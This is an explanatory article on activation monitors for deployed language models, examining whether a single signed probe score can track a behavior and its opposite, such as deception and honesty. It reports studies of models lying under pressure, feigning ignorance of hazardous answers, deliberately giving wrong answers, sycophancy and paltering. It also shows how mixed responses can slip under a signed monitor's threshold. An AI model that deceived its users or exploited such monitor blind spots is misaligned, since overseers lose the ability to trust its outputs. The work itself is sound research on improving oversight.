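# Monitoring a behavior and its opposite with a single latent in deployed language models

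## What an activation monitor measures and what counts as an opposite

An activation monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a deployed language model. It takes the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text and turns them into a score for some behavior, such as deception, or for some property of a request, such as harmfulness. Its main attraction is low cost, because the model computes those numbers anyway, whereas running a second language model of similar ability on every conversation could double the bill. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind already runs such monitors on user-facing versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

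Suppose a team wants an alert for deception. It collects examples, fits a monitor and picks a cutoff above which a response goes to a reviewer. The team now treats a high score as evidence of deception, but it must still decide whether a very low score counts as evidence of honesty. If it does, the team has a signed score, which monitors both behaviors with one number. If not, the team needs separate detectors, with a second score for honesty that has its own direction and threshold. The answer depends partly on how the model represents the two behaviors and partly on what "deception" and "honesty" mean.

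### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called the activation x, which is usually thousands of numbers long. A direction is a unit vector u in the same space. Projecting x onto u means taking the dot product u·x, a single number that measures how far x extends along u. This number is negative when x points the other way, whether or not a monitor uses the negative values.

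A linear probe computes s = w·x + b, where x is the model's activation, w is a list of learned weights and b shifts the zero point. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes the most studied version, a logistic regression on the activation at one layer and one token. Training adjusts w and b so that positive examples score high and negative examples score low. The logistic function converts s to a value between 0 and 1. Kramár and colleagues also test a version that averages w·x over all tokens of a prompt before adding b.

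Difference in means skips the fitting. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, use it for several binary concepts, harmless and harmful among them: they average the activations of each class and subtract the negative mean from the positive one. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, build a deception score the same way. They have a model role-play deceptive characters and honest ones, compute

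d = (mean activation of the deceptive roles) − (mean activation of the honest roles),

and score a new response by projecting its average activation onto d/‖d‖. The choice of which group to call deceptive fixes the sign. Swap the names and the result is an honesty score with exactly the same information in it. This is convenient, but it proves little. Any two piles of text, cookery columns and tax forms included, would give an axis with two ends by this recipe, so the existence of the axis is no evidence that the behaviors at its ends are opposites.

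Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start from the other side, without labels. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the value of latent i is

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i),

where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Another common design, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out, keeps only the K largest values and then applies ReLU as well. Some SAEs do allow negative values, but under the usual rule a latent has only one end. A latent for deception is at zero on an honest confession, and also on a list of prime numbers. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for secrecy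 and a different one for openness and honesty, each with its own direction. They also warned against reading too much into such finds, since a model can represent the idea of lying without lying.

### Thresholds and error rates

A monitor flags a response when its score passes a chosen threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of responses without the behavior that the monitor flags, and recall is the share of responses with the behavior that it flags. Teams often set the threshold to give a fixed FPR on a control set of ordinary responses. Al Zami and colleagues, for example, use a threshold that flags 1% of a model's answers to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. Precision is the share of flagged responses that have the behavior, and it falls as the behavior gets rarer. If 100 responses in 100,000 are deceptive, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% FPR correctly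 flags 90 responses and wrongly flags 999, so its precision is about 8%.

AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means the monitor tends to rank the opposite behavior above its target. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC as its main measure because it does not depend on a threshold, but notes that a deployed lie detector needs a strict limit on false positives. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at a strict threshold. In one dataset that Al Zami and colleagues examine, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, though earlier tests showed that it knows them. A probe at the model's middle layer ranks these lies well above honest answers but flags none of them at the 1% threshold.

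A team can read a monitor's scores as probabilities if the monitor is calibrated, so that, for example, about a fifth of the responses it scores at 0.2 have the behavior. A calibrated deception score of 0.02 means there is a 98% chance that the response is not deceptive. Calibration does not determine whether a response that is not deceptive counts as honest.

### Contradictories and contraries

What counts as an opposite depends on Aristotle's distinction between contradictories and contraries, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) sets out. "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting" are contradictories because one must be true and the other false. "He is happy" and "He is sad" are contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. Both rules apply only "at the same time and in the same respect", so a Dalmatian can be black in some places and white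 in others even though "black" and "white" are contraries.

"Deceptive" and "not deceptive" are contradictories, while "deceptive" and "honest" are at best contraries, and a probe's training labels determine which pair it learns. Hollinsworth and colleagues train their probe to output 1 when a response contains a statement the model believes to be false, and 0 otherwise. They say they do not aim to detect misleading but true statements, so a carefully slanted answer should score low, as a candid one should. The low end of Al Zami and colleagues' score can more reasonably be called honesty, because honest role-play defines it, but nothing in the score's construction determines where a response with no bearing on honesty should fall.

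Such responses are common. A recipe for lentil soup contains no lie and is honest in a thin sense, but the model had no reason to mislead anyone, so the recipe is no evidence of how it behaves when it does have a reason. Fiction is harder to classify. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another entity to bring about some outcome. This excludes errors and falsehoods without deceptive intent. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt in which a secret service agent has reason to hide a security breach from the President. The model denied the breach and, between lines of dialogue, described the agent's posture and expression. A benchmark would score this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone, any more than a novelist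 is when writing a character who lies.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured the size of the "neither" group. They pressed models to state falsehoods, asked about the same facts without pressure to establish what each model believed, and sorted the results into honest responses, lies, and a remainder of evasions, refusals and cases with no consistent belief. Their honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so it counts the remainder the same as honest responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest lie rate in their table, 26.6%, which gives it a score of 73.4%. No model in their comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27% of Claude's responses were neither honest nor lies. The prompts were designed to provoke lies, and the models date from early 2025, so the share in everyday traffic today could be quite different, but a response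 that isn't a lie still wouldn't necessarily be honest.

In Ren and colleagues' scheme, a model is either honest or lying when it takes a clear position on a question about which it has a consistent belief. If it lacks either the position or the belief, neither label applies. Aristotle gives a similar example: every living person is either sick or well, but if Socrates does not exist, "Socrates is sick" and "Socrates is well" are both false.

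Contraries exclude each other only in the same respect, so one response can have elements of both. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, use the term paltering for literally true statements that are meant to mislead, such as an assistant's description of a fund's strong past returns that omits its high risks. Conversely, in the economic model of *Truth and Deception* (2026), a literally untrue message need not deceive anyone, because a receiver who expects a predictable bias can correct for it. Smith and colleagues describe responses that combine a false answer with a frank admission. A user announces a plan to build a bioweapon and asks a virology question, to be answered with a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan.

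The opposite of a behavior is easier to name when the behavior is defined narrowly. *AgentDecept* (2026) defines separate probe targets for falsification, concealment and equivocation. The opposite of concealing a fact is disclosing it, and an agent can conceal a fact even if every sentence it writes is true.

Harmful and harmless come closer to true contradictories, provided "harmless" means only "not harmful". The Gemini monitors use this definition. Their benign training data includes ordinary user traffic and legitimate requests that resemble attacks, so a low score means only that the input is not an attack. This lets Kramár and colleagues act on both low and high scores. Their two-stage system passes an input as benign if it scores below a lower threshold, treats it as an attack if it scores above an upper threshold, and uses a language model to judge anything in between. A score in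 the middle means only that the probe's result is uncertain. If a team instead fills its harmless class with safety advice and crisis support, the pair become contraries. A question about the weather then fits neither class, and an answer that includes a working exploit along with sound warnings fits both.

Not every response is purely a refusal or purely compliance. A model that asks what the user means has so far done neither, and one that explains a synthesis but withholds the quantities has done some of each. Refusal is also easy to confuse with harmfulness, because models mostly refuse harmful requests. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by sorting instructions into four groups, according to whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. A refusal score used to detect harmfulness misses the harmful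 requests that the model accepted, which are the ones a misuse monitor is meant to catch. Harmfulness also differs from deception, and the labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) exclude a response that openly recommends something harmful without misleading anyone about it.

### Four states on one scale

Two behaviors that can each be present or absent give four states. The table shows these states for honesty and deception, assuming the team has a good detector for each and subtracts one score from the other to get a single signed number.

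| State | Example | Deception score | Honesty score | Deception minus honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive only | Denies knowing an answer it knows | high | low | high |
| Honest only | Admits a mistake despite pressure to hide it | low | high | low |
| Neither | Recipe for lentil soup | low | low | middle |
| Both | True account of a fund's returns, risks left out | high | high | middle |

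The soup and the fund get the same signed score because subtraction keeps only the difference between the two scores and discards their sum, which is needed to distinguish "neither" from "both". This is a problem even for a team that ignores low scores. If honest wording lowers the signed score, the paltering answer falls below the alert threshold, whereas a detector for deception alone might have caught it.

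A signed score is the special case of two detectors in which the second score is the first with its sign reversed. If the deception score is s_D = w_D·x + b_D and the honesty score is s_H = w_H·x + b_H, then w_H = −w_D and b_H = −b_D. The two directions are exact opposites, and s_D + s_H = 0 for every response. The monitor can still use separate thresholds, reporting deception when s_D > t_D and honesty when −s_D > t_H. If t_D is at least −t_H, there can be a middle band with neither label, but no response can receive both. If t_D is smaller than −t_H, some responses can receive both labels, but none can receive neither. For any fixed pair of thresholds, the monitor can therefore produce at most three of the four possible results (deception only, honesty only, both, or neither).

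This restriction has no drawback for behaviors that are contradictories. A perfect honesty detector would be a perfect deception detector with its sign reversed, and a second set of weights would only add another source of error.

The way a monitor combines token scores can loosen the restriction. Averaging preserves it, since the average of −s is minus the average of s, and also lets a lie in one sentence cancel a confession in the next. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe instead keeps the highest-scoring tokens, so that a long prompt does not dilute the signal from a short harmful passage. Applying that idea to each end of a signed score gives two detectors that share one direction, the maximum of s and the maximum of −s. These are not negatives of each other, so a response with both a lie and a confession can score high on each.

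Difference in means shows what the special case assumes about the model. Call the average activations of deceptive, honest and control responses μ_D, μ_H and μ_0. Then

μ_D − μ_H = (μ_D − μ_0) − (μ_H − μ_0).

The control average cancels, so the signed direction does not depend on where ordinary responses lie. Two separate detectors would use the two bracketed directions, which are exactly opposite only if μ_0 lies on the line segment between μ_D and μ_H. The definitions do not guarantee this.

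## Testing whether two behaviors lie on one line

A team can check whether the average ordinary response lies between the deceptive and honest averages, as a signed score assumes, but it needs three sets of responses instead of the usual two: deceptive, honest and neutral, where neutral means that the question of deceiving anyone never came up. It averages the activations of each set at the same layer and token positions and subtracts the neutral average, μ_0, from the other two:

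d_D = μ_D − μ_0 and d_H = μ_H − μ_0.

The test is the cosine of the angle between these two displacements,

cos(d_D, d_H) = (d_D · d_H) / (‖d_D‖ ‖d_H‖).

If the cosine between the two displacements is −1, they point in opposite directions, and a single direction can monitor both behaviors. If it is near 0, they are nearly perpendicular, so moving an activation toward honesty barely changes its deception score. A positive cosine means both behaviors differ from ordinary text in partly the same way, perhaps because the deceptive and honest examples all involve secrets and the neutral ones don't.

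The subtraction matters because comparing raw activations is a poor way to tell whether two behaviors are opposites. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) compared the cosines of synonym pairs with those of antonym pairs. In Pythia, a family of open models, the cosines differed modestly at the input layer, but the difference disappeared in later layers, although trained probes could still tell synonyms from antonyms. So the cosine between a model's activations for "honest" and "deceptive" can't show whether the behaviors are opposites.

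### Why two classes are not enough

With only two classes, the class means get opposite scores by construction. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) shows that if the zero point is midway between any two distinct class means, one mean scores plus half the distance between them and the other scores minus half. A response that scores zero isn't necessarily near the midpoint, because it can lie far away in a perpendicular direction.

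Suppose activations have only two dimensions, the average deceptive response is at (3, 1) and the average honest response is at (−1, 2). The difference in means is (4, −1) wherever the neutral average lies, but the cosine is not:

| Neutral average | Deceptive displacement | Honest displacement | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5) | (2, −0.5) | (−2, 0.5) | −1 |
| (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (−1, 2) | −0.14 |
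| (1, −10) | (2, 11) | (−2, 12) | 0.94 |
| (−1, 2) | (4, −1) | (0, 0) | undefined |

When the neutral average is at the midpoint, the two behaviors are exact opposites. In the last row, honest responses are ordinary responses, so there is no honesty displacement to measure, and a low score means only that deception is absent. A probe trained only on the deceptive and honest examples would be the same in all four cases.

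### A worked example

Take the second row, with neutral responses at the origin, and add a mixed response at (2, 3), which is the sum of the deceptive and honest displacements. It might be a reply that admits one mistake and hides another. The signed axis is (4, −1)/√17, the deception-only direction is (3, 1)/√10 and the honesty-only direction is (−1, 2)/√5. Projecting each response onto each direction gives these scores:

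| Response | Deceptive minus honest | Deception only | Honesty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deceptive (3, 1) | 2.67 | 3.16 | −0.45 |
| Honest (−1, 2) | −1.46 | −0.32 | 2.24 |
| Mixed (2, 3) | 1.21 | 2.85 | 1.79 |

With a threshold of 2, the signed score flags the purely deceptive response but misses the mixed one, while the deception-only score flags both. The honest part of the mixed response lowers its score by 1.46 points on the signed axis but by only 0.32 on the deception-only direction.

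A lower threshold on the signed axis would catch the mixed response too, but it would also raise more false alarms. Suppose individual responses scatter around these points with a standard deviation of 0.86 in every direction. A threshold of 2 then flags 1% of neutral responses on either axis. At that false-alarm rate, the signed score catches 18% of mixed responses and the deception-only score catches 84%.

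The signed axis separates deceptive from honest responses better than the deception-only direction does. The two class averages are 4.12 units apart on the signed axis and 3.48 on the deception-only direction, and with the same scatter, the AUROCs are 0.9997 and 0.998. The signed score will therefore do better on a benchmark that contains only clearly honest and clearly deceptive responses, even when it performs much worse on mixed ones.

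The example assumes that a mixed response is the sum of its parts. A real model may represent it differently, and the cosine does not measure this. A team should therefore also collect some mixed responses and check where they fall.

### Choosing the neutral examples

A neutral baseline is hard to set up because a model's everyday answers may already lean toward what a team would call honest. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) had language models play many roles and found that the main line of variation has the default assistant at one end, along with roles such as consultant and analyst, and figures such as a hermit, a ghost and a whale at the other. Traits such as "transparent" go with the assistant's end, and "enigmatic" and "subversive" with the opposite end.

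Role-play causes another problem. If a team elicits deception and honesty by assigning characters, as Al Zami and colleagues do, but uses plain assistant answers as its neutral set, both displacements include whatever role-play itself does to the activations. Call that shared shift s, and suppose the behaviors are otherwise exact opposites, +a and −a. The displacements are then s + a and s − a. If s is perpendicular to a, their cosine is

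(‖s‖² − ‖a‖²) / (‖s‖² + ‖a‖²).

When the two effects are equally large, the cosine is 0, and the team would wrongly conclude that two perfectly opposed behaviors are unrelated. A matched neutral set fixes this, for example the same role-play format with characters who have nothing to hide. Ordinary traffic is still the right control set for choosing a threshold.

Sampling error adds a bias in the same direction. Both displacements subtract the same estimate of μ_0, so any error in it adds a positive amount to their dot product. Splitting the neutral examples in half and using one half for each displacement removes this bias.

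An average can also hide how much the individual examples differ. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) pairs positive and negative examples, takes the difference in activation for each pair, and measures the cosine between each difference and the average difference. If these cosines are low, the average describes few of the examples, and the angle between two such averages is weak evidence about whether two behaviors lie on one line.

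There is no agreed cutoff for calling a pair opposite, but Bertolazzi and colleagues provide comparison values. In two Qwen models, the direction for logical validity had average cosines of −0.12 to −0.17 with the direction for harmlessness, a concept with no obvious connection to it. The −0.14 in the worked example is in that range. A large cosine can also mislead. The directions for validity and plausibility had cosines of 0.53 to 0.64, although the two properties are different, since a valid argument can have a false conclusion. Qwen2.5-32B confused these properties when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. It correctly judged every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61% of those with an implausible one.

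### Contrasts that fit one line

Some contrasts suit a single axis, and male/female is the standard example. *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (2021) reviews work on word embeddings, an older technique that assigns each word one fixed vector, and reports that gender measured as a binary opposition matches human ratings especially closely. Race does not fit a binary opposition as well. A gender axis also has a natural middle, where the word "table" can score near zero without misleading anyone.

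*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a similar distinction in language models. It summarizes earlier findings that models encode contrasts such as male/female as directions, whereas a concept with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal", corresponds to a vector with both a direction and a magnitude. The negative end of an animal score covers things as unrelated as rocks and verbs, which have in common only that they are not animals.

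Personality traits provide evidence closer to behavior. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate vector for each pole of five personality dimensions, such as outgoing and solitary, and found strongly negative cosines between opposite poles, as a signed score requires. However, each vector is the difference between responses to prompts that elicit a trait and prompts that suppress it, with no neutral class. A model told not to be outgoing will probably sound solitary, so the prompts may have produced some of the opposition.

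Steering (adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior) was also less symmetric than expected from the cosines. On a scale of 0 to 100, adding the "careless" vector raised carelessness from 2.8 to 83.8, while subtracting the "dependable" vector lowered dependability only from 93.5 to 68.9. Feng and colleagues attribute some of these asymmetries to the model's training, which already pushes it toward dependability. The two ratings are not strictly comparable, but subtracting a trait's vector evidently doesn't always have the same effect as adding the opposite trait's vector.

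### Truth and negation

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that a single direction does not fully capture the difference between true and false statements, even though these should be the best case for one axis because they are contradictories and leave no room for a neutral class. Models separate true from false affirmative statements ("Madrid is in Spain") along a different direction from negated ones ("Madrid is not in France"), so a probe trained only on affirmative statements fails on negated ones. Two directions account for this pattern. One separates true from false in general, and the other also separates them but reverses sign when the statement contains a negation.

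Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. Each fact appeared in four forms: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, negated and false. The truth direction t_A comes from the affirmative pair and t_N from the negated pair, and the cosine between them was −0.415. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked most negated falsehoods above negated truths. (Reversals like this also occur on deception benchmarks.)

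The reversal occurs because the cosine is negative. Since t_N points partly backward along t_A, true negated statements score lower on the affirmative axis than false ones. The sum t_A + t_N avoids this. If the two vectors have equal length, their sum is about 57 degrees from each, so true statements score higher than false ones in both the affirmative and negated sets. Vicidomini found that this general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated facts.

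One signed score can thus work for truth across both forms, but training on affirmative statements alone produces the wrong score. A second dimension did not help on 45 pairs of well-known facts, all stated affirmatively, where the single axis had an AUROC of 0.938 and a two-dimensional version had 0.931. On a mixture of two larger datasets covering many kinds of claim, the single axis fell to 0.638, while a probe that could use the whole activation reached 0.841. A team that validates a signed score on uniform examples may see no need for a second direction until the monitor runs on more varied text.

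The pattern also appears in Llama-2. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) varied both negation and the named country in statements about cities, and found three orthogonal directions in the model. One separated statements by whether they were true, another by whether they would be true with the negation removed, and the third by whether they contained a negation.

### Harmfulness and refusal

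Harmful requests and refusals usually occur together, so a safety team might assume that they share an axis. Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption with the two of their four groups that were exceptions, harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused.

The position of these exceptions depends on which token the researchers read. At the last token of the user's instruction, accepted harmful requests lie closer to other harmful requests. At the last token of the full prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they lie closer to accepted harmless ones. Refused harmless requests show the opposite pattern. The model therefore seems to encode harmfulness at the earlier position and refusal at the later one. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. The low cosine may partly come from reading the directions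 at different tokens, so the steering evidence is more convincing.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction were the same, since adding either to a harmless request can make the model refuse. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", which showed that it changed the model's judgment of the request. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", because it pushed the model toward words of refusal.

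None of this counts against using one signed score for harmful and harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector with such a score, which classifies a request by whether its activation is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. For Qwen2, it was 75% accurate on jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. They also found that harmfulness directions can vary between risk categories, so a single axis may fit some kinds of harm better than others.

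Training can change the geometry. *HARC* (2026), for example, is a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions to make models harder to jailbreak. A team that fine-tunes its model should repeat the test afterwards.

### Genuine and sycophantic agreement

A model that agrees with a user may be right, or it may be flattering a user who is wrong. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared the two behaviors using arithmetic problems and simple facts. In a typical sycophantic case, the user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees. The researchers kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

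In Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers. It fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered from layer 35. A team that tested only layer 5 would conclude that the behaviors were identical, or unrelated if it tested only layer 25. None of these values is near −1, even though the behaviors sound like opposites. Difference-in-means scores still separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97 in the middle layers, so high accuracy at telling two behaviors apart is not evidence that their directions are opposite.

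Steering supported the separation between sycophantic and genuine agreement. On a harder set of questions about common misconceptions, moving activations along the sycophantic direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 2.9 to 4.5 percentage points and the rate of genuine agreement by only 0.1 to 0.2. The effects are small, and Vennemeyer and colleagues derived the directions from synthetic data. They also compared each behavior with responses that lacked it, rather than comparing both behaviors with the same neutral set.

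A cosine similarity measured in one model is weak evidence about others, which may be organized differently. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* tested whether probes for sycophancy about facts transfer to sycophancy about opinions, and found more unified representations in some models and more distinct ones in others.

### Antonyms among sparse autoencoder latents

If models generally stored opposites as antipodal directions, SAE latents with opposite meanings should point in opposite directions. An exploratory study of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, tested this on 20 pairs of antonyms, such as happy and sad, at two layers of the 2-billion-parameter model. The average cosine between antonym latents was close to that of randomly chosen pairs. The researchers also compared the direction each latent uses to read an activation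 with the direction it uses to rebuild one. Those cosines averaged about 0.72 to 0.76, so the measure could detect a relationship where one existed.

They then searched the whole dictionary for the most opposed pairs of latents. At layer 10, the most opposed pair had a cosine of −0.99. One latent's label was about the word "Great" in phrases and titles, and the other's was about questions and conversions involving measurements. At layer 20, the most opposed pair also had a cosine of −0.99, and its labels were about the beginning of a text and technical jargon.

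These results depend on automatic labels, which are least reliable for the kind of latent that tends to form such pairs. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied Gemma Scope latents that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Most of those active on over 30% of tokens had a nearly antipodal partner, as if the SAE had used two one-ended latents to cover one line. (Such pairs disappear when latents can take negative values, as *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes.)

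The meaning of a pair could also change with the text. One pair tracked facts about casinos against a search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare against a press conference in another. A fixed label cannot describe such a pair, so some of the "unrelated" pairs at −0.99 may be true opposites whose meaning depends on context. This is a guess, because the antonym study does not report how often its latents were active. The low cosines for the antonyms also rely on labels, and latents labeled "happy" and "sad" may not represent happiness and sadness in general.

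A small steering experiment depends less on geometry. The researchers asked the model "How are you?" 20 times per condition and had GPT-4o judge the replies. Adding the "sad" latent steered 8 replies toward sadness, while subtracting the "happy" latent did so for only 2 and left 15 unchanged. For these two latents at least, subtracting happiness did not have the same effect as adding sadness.

### Deception and honesty

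There is less direct evidence on deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had Qwen models and DeepSeek variants with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of argument apart, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for Qwen 3B and nearly 100 for DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B.

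These models do not necessarily have 100 mechanisms for deception, because each round finds any remaining direction that helps predict the label, including directions for tone or vocabulary that happen to go with wrong answers. "The deception direction" is therefore one choice among many, and a deception probe and an honesty probe could have a low cosine merely because they rely on different cues. Averages from matched examples are a safer basis for the test. Boxo and colleagues also caution that a model asked to argue for a wrong answer may not really be deceiving.

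Deception and honesty may not be equally stable, even if they lie at opposite ends of one line. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) had models choose between an honest and a deceptive option in dilemmas where being honest meant losing something, such as a raise lost by giving a teammate credit for an analysis. Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new answer or adding random noise to the activations reversed deceptive choices more often than honest ones.

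They also took pairs of activations that led to the same choice, moved gradually from one to the other, and checked whether that choice kept a probability above 50% all the way. In Gemma 3 12B, it did for all 192 honest pairs but only 161 of 192 deceptive pairs (83.9%). The deceptive activations were also less alike, with an average cosine of 0.88 against 0.94 for honest ones. Qwen 3 4B showed no such gap between honest and deceptive pairs without noise, and a small one with it (85.4% of deceptive pairs against 89.6% of honest pairs at the highest noise level).

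The experiment measures which option a model recommends, not whether the model itself would lie. Neither it nor Boxo and colleagues' experiment includes a neutral class, so neither can give the cosine between the deceptive and honest displacements from neutral. Two clusters can lie in opposite directions from neutral even if one is more spread out. But if deceptive responses are more scattered, their average represents them less well, and thresholds at equal distances from the neutral average will miss more deception than honesty. A team running the test should measure the spread of each class along with the cosine.

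## Training detectors from labelled examples

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, so the negatives matter as much as the positives. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two difference-in-means scores for picking the right answer to multiple-choice science questions. Both scores start from a model's average activation on questions followed by their correct answers. One subtracts the average for the same questions with no answer, and the other subtracts the average for the same questions with wrong answers. In Gemma-2-2B, the highest-scoring option was correct 27.6% of the time with the no-answer comparison and 66.5% with the wrong-answer comparison. The no-answer direction was more consistent across questions, but it mainly measured whether the prompt contained an answer.

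A team training a deception monitor can compare deceptive responses with honest ones or with everything else the model writes. The two comparisons produce different detectors, even if the deceptive examples are identical.

### Four training designs

| Design | Examples it needs | Meaning of a low deception score |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive versus honest | Deceptive and honest responses, ideally to the same prompts | More like the honest examples than the deceptive ones |
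| Deceptive versus everything else | Deceptive responses and a broad sample of responses without deception | No sign of deception |
| Two probes, each against the rest | The same, with a separate label for whether each response is honest | No sign of deception; the honesty score shows whether there is any sign of honesty |
| One classifier with a class for each state | Examples of deceptive, honest, neither and both | Another state is more likely, and the classifier gives a probability for each |

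A deceptive-versus-honest probe is the usual way to get a signed score. With enough data, and if a linear boundary suits the classes, the score approaches

log p(x | deceptive) − log p(x | honest),

plus a constant that depends on the class sizes. Here p(x | deceptive) is the density of activation x among deceptive responses. Only the ratio counts, so an activation that is very rare in both classes can still get an extreme score. In the earlier worked example, the neutral average at the origin is closer to the honest average than to the deceptive one. With equal class sizes and the same scatter, the best possible deceptive-versus-honest probe gives a response at the origin a 97% probability of being honest, although it saw no neutral responses in training.

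Adding ordinary responses to the negatives, as Kramár and colleagues did for the Gemini monitors, corrects this. But if nearly all the negatives are recipes and coding help, a probe can separate them from the deceptive examples by detecting secrets or pressure, and it will then flag honest answers given under pressure. The team therefore needs plenty of honest responses from tempting situations, which a random sample of traffic may not contain.

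When honesty and deception each get a one-against-the-rest probe, the positive examples for the honesty probe should be responses where the model was honest despite having some reason not to be. The negatives include both lies and responses where honesty isn't at issue, such as recipes. Responses that are partly honest and partly deceptive are positives for both probes. Labelling them as negatives for honesty because they contain deception trains the probes to treat the two behaviors as mutually exclusive, which recreates much of the problem with a single signed score.

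A classifier with a class for each state gives every class k its own weights and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(w_k·x + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·x + b_j).

These probabilities sum to 1, so the classes must cover every case. In the worked example, a classifier with only deceptive, honest and neutral classes gives the mixed response a 96% probability of being deceptive and a 3% probability of being honest, which hides the admission in that response. A classifier with a fourth class for mixed responses gives that class a 97% probability.

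Such a classifier also contains a signed score, since the log of the ratio between the deceptive and honest probabilities is (w_D − w_H)·x + (b_D − b_H). *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) notes that the weights for each class are defined only up to a shift shared by all classes. That shift can change the cosine between w_D and w_H, so the cosine doesn't test whether the behaviors are opposites.

*The Shape of Beliefs* also reports that one-against-the-rest probes were less efficient at separating a class from all the others. This may be because a single threshold on a linear score can't isolate a class that lies between two others, such as neutral responses at 0 when deceptive ones lie at 1 and honest ones at −1. A softmax classifier can isolate the neutral class with weights of 1, 0 and −1 for deceptive, neutral and honest, and a bias toward neutral.

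### Statements that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, compared two-class and three-class probes on simple statements in 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The third class consisted of statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which the models could not know to be true or false. The two-class probes could abstain by labelling a statement "neither" unless a statistical procedure narrowed the answer to exactly one label. They still often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false.

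Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also trained three one-against-the-rest probes, for true, false and neither, and combined their scores with softmax. This classifier performed much better overall and transferred better to new subjects. Its directions for true and false were not exact opposites. Their effective rank, which is 1 for two directions on the same line and 2 for perpendicular ones, averaged 1.93. Under the usual definition, a cosine of about −0.5 gives that value, so the directions may still be partly opposed. The invented names may be part of the reason they were not exact opposites, since both probes were also trained to exclude statements full of unfamiliar words.

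### Instruction pairs

Models rarely deceive spontaneously, so labelled examples are hard to collect. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem with instruction pairs, in which the same statement follows an honest and a deceptive instruction. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the method:

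1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, and insert it as the model's response.
2. Run the model on it twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations at every token of the statement except the last five. These tokens might cover "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false.
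4. Train a logistic regression to tell which instruction came before the statement.

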